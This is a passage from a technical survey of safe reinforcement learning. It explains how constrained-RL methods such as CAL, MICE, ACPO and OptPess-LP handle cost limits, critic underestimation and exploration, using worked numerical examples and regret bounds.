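The extended barrier kept the average cost 3 to 6 percent below the limit on every task, while the other two methods each exceeded the limit on three tasks. It also earned more reward than the moving multiplier throughout, so early caution didn't reduce reward in this comparison.

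The barrier may not be the only reason for the method's results, because the method also gives a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus depends on the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, so driving straight at a hazard (+2) earns the same bonus as swerving away (−2). This is an odd incentive in a method meant to prevent violations. Yang and colleagues also state that, from any initial policy, their method accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, by an amount that grows without bound. If violation counts only the cost above the limit, this can't hold for every problem, because both totals are zero when no policy can exceed the limit.

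*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the multiplier instead of a barrier. For a fixed policy, the exact solution sets the multiplier to zero when cost is below the limit and to its maximum when cost is above it. The paper replaces this jump with a gradual response based on two average costs, the ordinary average and one that gives more weight to episodes that do well on reward minus weighted cost. The multiplier turns on when the sum of the two averages exceeds the limit.

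If every episode has the same cost, the two averages are equal, and the weight before any cap is $\beta(2J_C-d)$ for a strength $\beta$. With a limit of 25, the weight becomes positive once the cost passes 12.5. This weight doesn't accumulate past violations, so the cost settles at a level that depends on $\beta$. Suppose again that a weight of 0.5 holds the cost steady. At $\beta=0.02$, the cost settles at 25. At 0.04, it settles at 18.75, which is more cautious than necessary. At 0.01, it settles at 37.5, so starting the penalty early isn't enough by itself to keep a policy within its limit.

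Yu and colleagues prove that the right $\beta$ recovers the solution of the constrained problem in finite settings, but their formula for $\beta$ requires the optimal multiplier, so in practice a designer has to tune $\beta$. In HASARD, a set of tasks solved from first-person images, their method earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the average cost limits.

### Switching objectives and moving the limit

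CRPO only raises reward while the policy is within the cost limit and only lowers cost while it is over, so it needs no weight on cost. It responds to a violation without the delay of a multiplier, but its reward steps can carry the policy straight back over the limit. When Ma and colleagues tested CRPO on two goal tasks and two circle tasks with a limit of 25, its final cost was over the limit on all four, ranging from 30 on one goal task to 109 on one circle task.

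Ma and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite problem, in which a policy meets its limit early and then gets stuck with little reward. Their method, ACPO, starts with a loose limit and alternates between maximizing reward within the current limit and minimizing cost while keeping the reward it has reached. Suppose the robot starts with a limit of 60 and reaches a reward of 18. If it can keep that reward at a cost of 45, then 45 becomes the next limit. Cost reductions may not sacrifice reward here, as they may in the ordinary CMDP.

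If the alternation settles at a cost above the intended limit, ACPO moves to the nearest policy with a somewhat lower cost and starts again. If it settles far below the intended limit, ACPO loosens the current limit.

ACPO uses IPO to solve each of its two problems, so IPO with a fixed limit is the natural comparison. On the goal tasks, ACPO's costs were slightly lower than IPO's, and it earned slightly more reward, with 26.5 against 25.5 for the car and 22.4 against 20.8 for the point robot. Its costs were still 26.9 and 26.7, just over the limit of 25. Ma and colleagues judge a cost by how close it is to 25 from either side, so they rate 26.9 as better than PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, although only 21.0 meets the limit. ACPO is meant to correct excessive caution, but it was too cautious on one circle task, where its cost was 1.1 and it earned less reward than IPO.

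ACPO's clearest gain was on a simulated four-legged robot, where every method met all the cost limits. Its normalized reward was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO with fixed limits and 0.86 for IPO with limits that tightened on a preset schedule. Loosening the limits early therefore helped little by itself. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the stage that lowers cost while protecting reward.

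Milosevic and colleagues argued the opposite for C3PO, that staying away from the limit early on helps. Both arguments concern poor local optima, and which one applies probably depends on whether training must pass through unsafe policies to reach good ones. ACPO can do so only by violating the intended limit. Ma and colleagues accept this because they require only the final policy to be safe.

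## Should cost estimates be biased upward?

A multiplier or penalty can respond only to the cost information it receives, much of which comes from a critic. Even if the critic's errors are random and average out to zero, using its estimates to choose actions tends to favor those whose cost it has underestimated. Some methods therefore raise the estimates on purpose. Whether this helps depends largely on where they raise them, since raising every estimate by the same amount only tightens the limit.

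### How random errors become a bias

Suppose the robot can choose among several actions that all have a true cost of 10. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, so each estimate is right on average. If training picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages

$$10-3\,e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For two actions $e_n$ is 0.56 and the lowest estimate averages 8.3. For five actions $e_n$ is 1.16 and it averages 6.5. The true cost is still 10 whichever action training picks.

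Training also considers reward, which weakens the effect. Suppose the five actions have the same true reward and the reward critic's errors have the same spread. Choosing the highest value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost then lowers the chosen action's cost estimate by

$$3\,e_n\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

on average. At $\lambda=0$ there is no bias, because cost plays no part in the choice. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate averages 7.5, and with a very large multiplier it approaches 6.5. The underestimate is therefore worst when the weight on cost is high, which is usually when the policy is over its limit.

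A critic also learns partly from its own estimates, because its training target for an action is the current step's cost plus $\gamma$ times the estimated cost from the next state onward. If selection lowers that next estimate by 0.1 at every step, the underestimate can build up to $0.1\cdot0.99/0.01=9.9$ with $\gamma=0.99$.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that underestimation does more damage for cost than for reward. A reward critic that underestimates every action's value by 5 still ranks the actions correctly, but a cost critic with the same error can make a policy that is over the limit look safe. A multiplier updated from the critic's estimates then falls when it should rise. Methods that update the multiplier from measured episode costs avoid this mistake, but they still rely on the critic to determine which actions caused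 the cost.

Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in an *off-policy* method, which learns from stored experience collected by older policies. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, also found underestimation in CPO and in PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, both of which learn from fresh data. During training, the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost of 1000 episodes under the current policy.

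### The smaller of two critics, or the larger

Selection also makes reward estimates too high. The standard remedy, popularized by the algorithm TD3, is to train two reward critics and use the smaller estimate. Reusing that code for cost makes the underestimation worse. The table continues the example of actions with a true cost of 10 and assumes the two critics make independent errors.

| Cost estimate used | One action, no choice | Lowest of two actions | Lowest of five actions |
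|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Smaller of two critics | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Larger of two critics | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.9 |

Using the smaller estimate understates cost by 1.7 before training chooses an action, and choosing among five actions lowers the estimate by almost 3 more. Giving cost the same protection as reward therefore requires using the larger estimate, as it did with clipping.

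Taking the maximum corrects the underestimation imperfectly. It slightly overcorrects when there are two actions and undercorrects when there are five. Two critics that learn from the same data also tend to make similar mistakes, so their estimates differ less and taking the maximum has less effect. Gao and colleagues tested the larger of two cost critics' estimates on Safety Gym's goal tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

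### Adding the critics' disagreement

CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It replaces the cost estimate with

$$\hat Q_C=\text{mean of the critics}+k\cdot\text{standard deviation of the critics}.$$

If two critics estimate 18 and 24, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 3. The formula gives 24, the larger estimate, when $k=1$, and 18, the smaller, when $k=-1$. With $k=0.5$ the result is 22.5, and with $k=2$ it is 27, which is higher than either estimate. The critics' estimates should be close where the robot has plenty of experience and further apart where it has little, so a positive $k$ adds most to the cost of unfamiliar actions.

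CAL combines this estimate with a penalty of the same form as APPO's, which raises the weight on cost when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three other off-policy methods on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, running each task six times. CAL reached a given reward with fewer samples and fewer violations during training than the others.

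They also removed the pessimism by setting $k$ to zero. Violations rose considerably, and on two of the tasks with buttons the policy never settled within its limit. Setting $k$ too high reduced reward. On two example tasks, $k=0.5$ with the penalty gave far fewer violations than a much larger $k$ without it. Some of CAL's advantage over other methods therefore comes from the penalty damping swings in cost, not from raising the estimates.

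Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad one would have done harm until the next update. In the fourth week, CAL missed 17.3 percent of the targets, while the four other methods missed 19.5 to 23.1 percent. The advertisers' total payments, which the platform wanted to maximize, were more than twice as high under CAL as under the best alternative. Pessimism about costs didn't require giving up reward here, but the comparison is again between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

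Disagreement among critics can fail to warn of danger when costs are rare. If the stored experience includes no contact with a particular hazard, all the critics may predict a cost near zero there, and adding even a large multiple of their disagreement will not raise the estimate much. On one of the button tasks, even CAL's raised estimate was not too high early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of cost signals.

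Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested what disagreement between critics measures. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the size of the critics' errors (−0.03), and it identified the worst tenth of the predictions hardly better than chance. It was a sign of unfamiliarity instead, because when Hou and colleagues removed a region of the robot's experience and retrained the critics, disagreement became better at identifying that region. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.75 for one kind of region and from 0.57 to 0.67 for another. Critics that learn from the same targets can also agree on a wrong estimate, so adding disagreement to a cost estimate doesn't produce the kind of confidence bound that theorists prove for simpler problems.

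### A penalty that is usually switched off

BCPPO uses disagreement more sparingly. It leaves the cost estimate alone and adds the disagreement $\sigma$ of five critics to the cost advantage:

$$A=\operatorname{norm}(A_R)-\lambda\,\operatorname{norm}(A_C+\beta h\,\sigma).$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that FSRL also applies to each batch. If the critics disagree equally about every action, subtracting the mean removes the penalty, so only differences in disagreement matter. The factor $h$ comes from an option-pricing formula, but it is constant when the settings are fixed. At the default settings $\beta h$ is about 0.0022, so a disagreement of 3 adds 0.0065 to the cost advantage. For the same disagreement, CAL with $k=0.5$ would add 1.5 to the cost estimate.

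The multiplier $\lambda$ also controls the penalty. When the policy is comfortably within its limit, $\lambda$ is zero, so disagreement adds no penalty for unfamiliar actions. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was positive in only 14.2 percent of the recorded updates.

Hou and colleagues trained BCPPO and six other methods five times on each of five tasks. They replaced the usual costs with an artificial one that combines a small cost for large movements with an occasional spike. They judged the final policies by reward and by the average cost in the worst 5 percent of episodes. With 20 test episodes, that is the cost of the single worst episode. No other method did better than BCPPO on both measures in any task.

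This result is weaker than it sounds, because a method can achieve it by being cautious and giving up a lot of reward. On the four-legged ant robot, both methods kept costs far below the limit, but BCPPO's reward was 1287 and CPO's was 4574. Disagreement can't explain BCPPO's caution there, because the multiplier was positive in only 0.1 percent of updates.

In a separate set of shorter runs, Hou and colleagues removed the penalty.

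| Task | Reward with penalty | Reward without | Worst-episode cost with penalty | Worst-episode cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press buttons | 16.3 | 15.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Push a box | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 851 | 534 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The penalty raised the worst-episode cost on the first task and lowered it slightly on the other two, but results varied so much between runs that none of these differences is reliable. A clear effect was unlikely because the coefficient is so small and the multiplier is mostly zero. The table also covers only final policies, so it doesn't show whether the penalty prevented violations during training.

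### Remembering where the hazards were

Gao and colleagues use past danger instead of unfamiliarity. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the robot incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. For the current state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state in a compressed description of the robot's surroundings. If all ten stored states match the current one exactly, the extra cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales these values and trains the cost critic on the real cost plus $\beta c^I$.

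The weight $\beta$ is meant to keep the estimates from becoming too high. After each update, the rule for it is

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta-\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the critic's error, $\alpha$ its learning rate and $n$ the number of updates so far. The true cost is unknown, so MICE estimates the error from the costs in sampled episodes. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $c^I=1$. Leaving out the factor $\gamma^n$, an estimate that is 2 too low raises $\beta$ to 0.7, and one that is 3 too high lowers it to 0.2.

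The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost depends on this. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and less than 0.01 after 500. It shrinks even if the critic still underestimates the cost, so the rule as written corrects late errors much less than early ones.

For a policy update inside a trust region, the extra cost affects the worst-case bound in the same way as a stricter limit. CPO guarantees a cost of at most $d$ plus an error term, while MICE guarantees at most $d-I$ plus a similar error term, where $I$ is the total extra cost the new policy is expected to incur. If $I$ is 3, a limit of 25 becomes 22. Unlike a lower fixed limit, the extra cost tightens the bound most for policies that drive near remembered hazards.

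Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four robots with speed limits, running each task six times with a cost limit of 25. MICE can be added to an existing method, so they ran CPO and the PID-controlled multiplier with and without it. With both methods, MICE reduced violations during training, and reward was about the same or higher. On the robots with speed limits, MICE kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Plain CPO earned more reward when a car had to reach goals, and the plain PID method earned more on the ant robot, but each exceeded the limit on that task.

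Another test replaced the remembered cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimated cost everywhere without indicating where the hazards are. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that where the pessimism is applied matters more than how much is applied.

### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

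*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* builds the upward bias into the critic's training. Its critic estimates the probability that an episode will end in a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Let $y$ be the ordinary training target. The critic minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_C]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C-y)^2\big].$$

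The first part raises estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. For a single state, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_C(a)=y(a)+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\Big),$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the action's share of the data. Suppose driving straight and swerving both have a target of 0.10, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The robot drove straight in 20 percent of the stored experience, but its current policy does so 60 percent of the time. The estimate for driving straight doubles to 0.20. The estimate for swerving, which makes up 80 percent of the data and 40 percent of the policy, falls to 0.075. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

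So the critic is pessimistic about the policy as a whole, but not about every action. If the policy behaves exactly as in the data, the estimates don't change. The bias is strongest when the policy has moved away from its stored experience, which is also when the critic's errors are likely to be largest.

During training, the robot uses the critic to reject actions before taking them. It samples actions from its policy and keeps only those whose estimated risk is below

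$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\text{failure rate in the last round}),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted probability of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.02, an action's estimated risk may be at most 0.0001. If the recent rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no genuine probability can meet it. The robot then takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

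The paper also proves a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. The bound has the same error term as CPO's, minus $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. But at the settings that gave CPO an error term of 140, the overestimate would have to be 1.4 to cancel that term, which is larger than any probability can be.

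The experiments used five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze with traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. They compared the conservative critic with CPO, with an unconstrained method, with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and with a safety critic that uses the disagreement of several networks. Over four runs per task, the conservative critic had up to 50 percent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and the disagreement-based critic also came close to zero failures in the end, so the conservative critic mostly improved safety during training. Because the main experiments vary the permitted failure probability but keep the upward bias, the filter on actions may account for part of the improvement.

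### Learning from a fixed record

The conservative safety critic adapts an idea from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from recorded data. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, lowers the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data. The conservative safety critic reverses the sign of this adjustment to raise the estimated cost of such actions.

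Offline learning needs an upward bias in cost estimates more than ordinary training does. Suppose the data clearly show that one action costs 10. Four other actions each cost 12, but they rarely appear in the data, so the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of these four estimates is 8.9 on average, so training will usually prefer one of the unfamiliar actions. A robot that could try that action during training would soon discover its true cost, but an offline system can't discover it until it is deployed. Adding one standard deviation to each unfamiliar estimate raises the average of the lowest to 11.9, so training usually chooses the familiar action, which does cost the least.

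In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) bias both the reward and cost estimates. Their method, FASP, uses a generative network to produce actions missing from the data and a classifier to identify which are unsafe or unfamiliar. It then trains the reward critic to give these actions lower values and the cost critic to give them higher ones. Taking the minimum of several reward estimates and the maximum of several cost estimates biases them in the same directions.

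FASP also accounts for actions that are dangerous before they incur any cost. A car heading for a wall may have incurred no cost yet but already be unable to stop in time. Tao and colleagues therefore score each recorded action by the largest discounted cost that follows within a fixed number of steps. If a collision with a cost of 1 comes five steps later, the action's score at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.95, although its immediate cost is zero. On a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning, they report competitive reward and better safety than earlier methods.

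### Can the robot find out that it was too careful?

Experience corrects underestimated costs more readily than overestimated ones. Suppose a robot can drive through a gap between two hazards or take a detour with a cost of 5. If the gap's true cost is 2 but the critic estimates 9, the robot takes the detour and collects no experience that would lower the estimate. If the true cost is 9 but the critic estimates 1, the robot drives through, incurs the cost a few times and learns to avoid the gap. Overestimates therefore tend to last, and deliberately raising estimates creates more of them. This problem doesn't arise in offline training, where the robot collects no new experience whatever the estimates are.

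Wu and colleagues reply that their bias shrinks by itself. As training settles near a good policy, experience accumulates there, the critics' estimates converge, and the policy can move closer to the real limit. On two example tasks, the difference between the critics' estimates fell toward zero and the raised estimate approached the true cost. But this answers the objection only for places the robot visits. In the example, the critics' estimates for the gap may continue to differ for as long as the robot takes the detour.

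MICE lowers its extra cost when sampled episodes show that an estimate is too high, but the robot collects no such samples from a gap it avoids. The extra cost there still disappears, because the memory holds only unsafe states that the previous policy encountered, and the weight on them fades. The robot may then try the gap again. A real hazard also drops out of memory once the robot successfully avoids it, and from then on only the critic's own estimate keeps the robot away.

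Another reply is to use different estimates for learning and for exploring. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) does this with a method called COX-Q. Each critic predicts a range of possible totals instead of one average. For learning, the method pools these predictions and discards the highest for reward and the lowest for cost. For exploring, it does the opposite, shifting the robot's action toward high reward estimates and, when cost is over the limit, toward low cost estimates.

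COX-Q then uses the average cost estimate to limit how far an exploratory action may depart from the policy's usual one. If the estimate is 20, the cost limit is 25, and cost rises by 10 per unit of departure, the robot may depart by at most half a unit. If the estimate is already over the cost limit and departing would raise it further, the robot takes the usual action.

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with CAL and with ORAC, a 2025 method by James McCarthy and colleagues that also explores optimistically but doesn't enforce a cost limit while collecting data. They gave ORAC the same kind of critics as COX-Q, so the two methods differ mainly in how they explore. The table shows collisions and departures from the road during training in a driving simulator, and collisions in 2000 test episodes there afterwards.

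| Scenario | Training accidents, CAL | COX-Q | ORAC | Test collisions, CAL | COX-Q | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1544 | 1665 | 3215 | 186 | 99 | 97 |
| Intersection | 739 | 1123 | 3589 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| T-junction | 1675 | 1794 | 3837 | 36 | 21 | 28 |

CAL had the fewest accidents during training but about twice as many collisions as COX-Q in the final test. This fits the objection that caution during training leaves the final policy less well informed. But CAL also uses simpler critics than COX-Q, and Li and colleagues trained each method only once because the runs were slow. The comparison with ORAC isolates the effect of exploration better. Limiting exploration cut training accidents by about half to two thirds, and the final policy was roughly as safe or safer. ORAC's policy also ran out of time in 887 of the 2000 overtaking episodes, while COX-Q's never did.

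How much the objection matters depends on how much harm the agent does while learning. For a simulated car, 384 extra accidents at an intersection may be worth 11 fewer collisions later, but for a real car they would not be. If a real car overestimates the cost of entering a gap and stays out of one it could have passed through, it only loses time.

On navigation tasks in Safety Gym, where contact with hazards is rare, optimistic exploration made little difference. With or without it, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit during both data collection and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle on such tasks, rather than how the robot explores. They suggest replaying the rare costly experiences more often, which would give the critics better information instead of a larger bias.

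## Can an agent learn an unknown environment without breaking the limit?

Theorists have proved that, in small problems, an agent can explore an unknown environment and, with high probability, keep the expected cost of every policy it uses within the limit. The agent has to start with a policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the limit, and it collects less reward while it learns. The methods in these proofs raise the cost estimate, as pessimistic critics do, but they calculate the increase from the amount of data, which makes a proof possible.

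### An estimate of 20 and a limit of 25

*Regret* is the reward that the agent misses while it learns. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit and $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, the regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_k)\big).$$

Suppose $\pi^*$ earns 15 per episode. An agent that earns 12 in each of its first 100 episodes and 15 thereafter has a regret of 300, which never grows. An agent that settles at 14 adds 1 to its regret in every episode. *Cumulative violation* adds up the cost above the limit in the same way, though definitions differ on whether cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Many of the proofs show that a total over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt K$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on the total is ten times as large, and the bound on the average per episode is a tenth as large.

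The agent also needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are. A *confidence interval* is an estimate plus or minus a radius, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The radius usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

An agent that is optimistic about reward ranks policies by the upper ends of their reward intervals. If the interval is 9 to 11 for a familiar route and 4 to 16 for an unfamiliar one, the agent tries the unfamiliar one. Either that route turns out to be good, or the new data lower its upper end below 11 and the agent returns to the familiar route.

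Worse, optimism about cost can keep an agent using a policy that breaks the limit. Suppose that after 100 episodes a policy has an estimated cost of 20 with a confidence radius of 8, and the limit is 25. An optimistic agent uses the lower end of that range, 12, and permits the policy. If the true cost is 27, the estimate will drift up to 27, but the lower end will stay below the limit until the radius falls to 2. That takes 1600 episodes in total, so the agent can exceed the limit by 2 in each of 1500 further episodes.

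A pessimistic agent uses the upper end, 28, and forbids the policy. If the estimate stays at 20, the radius has to fall to 5 before the agent can permit the policy, and $8\sqrt{100/n}=5$ gives $n=256$ episodes. But the agent can't collect data by running a forbidden policy. It has to learn from permitted policies that visit the same states and take the same actions, so it needs at least one permitted policy to start with.

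### Permitting whatever might be safe

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, the 2020 paper that warned of error cancellations, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. Its method, OptCMDP, searches all the models of the environment that fit the data and picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward among those that appear to meet the limit. Over $K$ episodes, regret and cumulative violation both grow as $\sqrt K$, even when episodes below the limit can't offset those above it. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks toward zero, but the total can grow without bound.

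### Starting from a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, remove the violations with a method called OptPess-LP. The agent must know a strictly safe policy and its expected cost $c_0$. Its *margin* is $m=d-c_0$. For each action in each state, the agent raises both estimates:

$$\bar r=\hat r+\alpha_r\beta,\qquad \bar c=\hat c+\alpha_c\beta,\qquad \beta=\sqrt{Z/n}.$$

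Here $n$ is the number of earlier visits, and $Z$ grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. With $S$ states and $T$ steps per episode, $\alpha_c$ is $1+ST$. It is this large because the agent may also be wrong about which state comes next, and such an error can affect the cost of every later step. The method then solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

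At first every policy may fail that test, even the safe one, because the agent has hardly any data. So the agent runs the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and the limit. With a radius of $80/\sqrt n$, as in the example above, a safe policy that costs 15 has a midpoint of 20, so the radius must fall to 5, which takes 256 episodes. If the safe policy costs 24, the radius must fall to 0.5, which takes 25,600 episodes, because the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the gap between $c_0$ and the limit.

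The actual radii are far larger than in this example. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tested OptPess-LP on a problem with three states, two actions and six steps per episode. The cost limit was 3, and the safe policy's cost was 0.6. With a million planned episodes and a permitted failure probability of 1 percent, Liu and colleagues' formulas require about 230,000 visits to each state and action on the safe policy's path before the agent may try anything else. In *DOPE*'s experiments, the agent did keep to its safe policy for very long stretches, with no violations but high regret.

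### When the agent knows no safe policy

Liu and colleagues also give a variant, OptPess-PrimalDual, for an agent that knows only that some policy with cost $c_0$ exists. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and an optimistic cost estimate. It is cautious only in setting the limit, which it lowers by an amount $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. Errors from the optimistic estimates add up to order $\sqrt K$, but the reductions in the limit add up to the same order and cancel them, so the cumulative violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

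That constant may be very large because the proof allows an initial period before $\epsilon_k$ falls to half the margin, and on the three-state problem this period lasts about 38 million episodes. The guarantee also covers only the signed sum of violations, so a method that oscillates above and below the limit can satisfy it.

The idea of a shrinking reduction comes from work on *bandits*, one-step problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward and cost. In *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021), the bound on violation reaches zero after a number of rounds inversely proportional to the fourth power of the available margin, so halving the margin multiplies the number of rounds by sixteen.

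Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, use random sampling instead of optimism to explore. Before each episode, their agent draws a model of the environment, with probability proportional to how plausible the data make it, and plans as if that model were true, using a multiplier and a lowered limit. Where the agent knows little, the draws differ widely, so it tries different actions. Kalagarla and colleagues report better results in simulation than OptPess-LP or *DOPE*'s method. Their guarantee on violation is weaker, since it averages over the environments the agent initially considered possible and again lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

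An agent can limit violations without letting safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, but the regret bound is then larger. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks only as $k^{-1/6}$, where $k$ is the episode number. The total violation, counting only episodes that exceed the original limit, then stays nearly constant as the number of episodes $K$ grows, but the regret bound rises to $K^{5/6}$. For a million episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000, whereas $\sqrt K$ is 1000.

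*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead confines violations to an estimation phase, in which the agent finds a safe policy and a cautious upper bound on the policy's cost. The agent then uses both as if it had known them from the start.

### Less pessimism with the same guarantee

DOPE, the method of Bura and colleagues, addresses OptPess-LP's reluctance to explore. Its agent may plan with whichever plausible model promises the most reward, in addition to raising the reward of unfamiliar actions. A favorable model may also understate cost. The cost estimate therefore includes a penalty at least as large as the difference that an error in the model could make, so that

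$$\text{true cost}\ \le\ \text{cost under the chosen model}+\text{penalty}\ \le\ d.$$

Bura and colleagues compared the methods on the three-state problem and on a simulated media player. The player chooses between a fast and a slow connection at each step. The goal is to keep its buffer from running empty while using the fast connection in at most half of the steps. Averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP had the lowest regret on the media task but broke the limit substantially. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke it, and DOPE left its safe policy much sooner than OptPess-LP.

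In the experiments, starting with a safe policy closer to the limit lowered regret a little, although a smaller margin makes the theoretical bound worse. A less cautious starting policy presumably earns more reward from the first episode, which can outweigh a longer wait for a better policy.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, which shrinks the penalty further. DOPE's penalty is large enough to cover the possibility that each wrongly predicted state could determine the cost of all remaining steps. DOPE+ uses the variance of the future cost instead. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these variances add up to at most $2T^2$, while DOPE's assumption allows $T^3$. This removes a factor of $\sqrt T$ from the regret bound, which is about 5.5 for a 30-step episode.

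In an experiment on a three-state problem with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither broke the limit. The experiment must have used smaller constants than the theorem, because no policy would ever pass the safety check with the printed ones. One term of the printed penalty is more than $10^4T^2S^2$ divided by the number of visits. Even after 200,000 visits, that term adds over 400 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

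The table gives the leading terms of the bounds, without constants and logarithms. Here $A$ is the number of actions. Every method assumes finitely many states and actions.

| Method | What the agent must know | Regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No safe policy | $T^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $T^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\frac{T^3}{m}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | None |
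| OptPess-PrimalDual | That a policy with cost $c_0$ exists | $\frac{T^3}{m}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Bounded signed sum |
| Safe posterior sampling | That every possible model has a policy with cost at most $c_0$ | $\frac{T^{2.5}}{m}\sqrt{S^2AK}$, on average | Bounded signed sum, on average |
| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\frac{T^3}{m}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | None |
| DOPE+ | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\frac{T^{2.5}}{m}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | None |

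"None" means that with high probability no policy has an expected cost over the limit.

### Why a small margin is expensive

The effect of the margin is easiest to see in S-OPS, a method that Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyze and improve. Before each episode, the agent works out a promising candidate policy and its pessimistic cost $w$. If $w$ is over the limit, the agent tosses a weighted coin and runs the known safe policy instead with probability

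$$\frac{w-d}{w-c_0}.$$

For the candidate with a pessimistic cost of 28, the agent must use the safe policy in $3/23$ of episodes, or 13 percent, if the safe policy has a cost of 5. If the safe policy has a cost of 24, that share rises to $3/4$, so the agent can try the candidate in only one episode out of four.

Suppose again that the estimate stays at 20 and the radius is $80/\sqrt n$, where $n$ now counts only episodes under the candidate. To get from 100 such episodes to 256, the agent must also run the safe policy about $180/m$ times, which is 9 times at a margin of 20 and 180 times at a margin of 1.

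Choosing the policy by coin flip is "safe" only in the sense that the expected cost, averaged over both outcomes, is within the limit. When the candidate is chosen, the robot spends a whole episode following a policy whose true cost may be 28.

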